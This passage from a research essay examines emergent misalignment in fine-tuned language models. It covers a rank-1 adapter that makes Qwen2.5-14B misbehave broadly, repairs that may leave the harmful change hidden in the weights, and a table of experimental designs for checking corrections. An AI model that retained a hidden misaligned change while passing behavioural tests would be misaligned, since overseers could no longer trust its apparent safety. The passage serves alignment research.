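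*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains a randomly initialised model to imitate one that has gone through unlearning. The new model can copy the old one's behaviour without starting from its weights, so it should contain much less hidden knowledge. Comparing how quickly these two models and a third, pretrained on filtered data, relearn the removed knowledge helps separate what a model does from what its weights still contain.

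### A small adapter with broad effects

Researchers know the complete change when they freeze a model and train only a small adapter. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues used this set-up to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful response starts to behave badly on unrelated requests. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce this misalignment. The group also reported that removing one direction from the hidden states largely stopped the behaviour.

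*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses the same kind of adapter to test how robust this misalignment and its repair are. It fine-tunes Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on a dataset of risky financial advice. A rank-1 adapter on one matrix in a layer of this model has fewer than 20,000 parameters, less than one in 700,000 of the total. The set-up multiplies the adapter's effect by a large scaling factor, so a change with few parameters needn't be weak.

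A change that takes few bits or few parameters, and perhaps one that takes few activation directions, can have serious consequences. Even if one vector reproduced everything DPO does, we wouldn't know from that whether DPO had made the model safer or more dangerous.

Removing a direction from the hidden states can stop the behaviour, but the adapter that caused it stays in the weights. Repair by further training can leave the old change in place too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) merges a misaligned adapter into the model, then trains a second adapter on good responses. Leaving out scaling factors, each affected matrix becomes

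$$W+B_1A_1+B_2A_2$$

where the first product is the harmful change and the second is the repair. This equals the original $W$ only if the two products cancel exactly. Good answers to a set of test prompts don't show that they do. The repaired model might still misbehave on other prompts, or become misaligned again more quickly, as Huang and colleagues' reversed models became safe again more quickly after more safety training.

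Hidden states can reveal a change that test prompts miss. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's hidden states before and after narrow fine-tuning, and finds readable traces of the training in the differences. Running the same comparison on a repaired model would show whether the repair had removed the traces as well as the behaviour. Preference training may leave traces that are harder to read, because its data cover many subjects.

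### Which mistakes each design prevents

A successful correction can mislead if it restores only one summary metric, turns a complex mechanism on or off without revealing it, produces the behaviour itself instead of reversing what fine-tuning changed, or works no better than an unrelated correction. The table shows which of these problems each experimental design can rule out.

| Design | Repairs only one figure | Flips a switch on a large program | Supplies the behaviour | Unrelated correction works too |
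|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing and pruning | No | Partly: can find abilities that outputs hide | Pruning mostly does, because it only deletes | No |
| Retraining, compared with a model that never had the ability | No | Partly: finds what retraining quickly uncovers | Partly: other things also affect speed | No |
| Retraining on some facts and testing on others | Yes: many separate answers must be right | Yes, unless each fact has its own switch | Yes, if the facts are independent | No |
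| Retraining on unrelated text | No | Partly: some switches may stay off | Yes, if the text contains no clues | No |
| Pretraining on filtered data as a comparison | No | Partly: shows how a model behaves with little to hide | Partly: gives the cost of learning from scratch | No |
| Training a small adapter on a frozen model | No | Yes: the adapter contains the whole change | No | Yes, if researchers compare the correction with the adapter's effect |
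| Comparing hidden states before and after training | No | Partly: can reveal changes that outputs hide | No | Partly: shows whether the states moved the same way |
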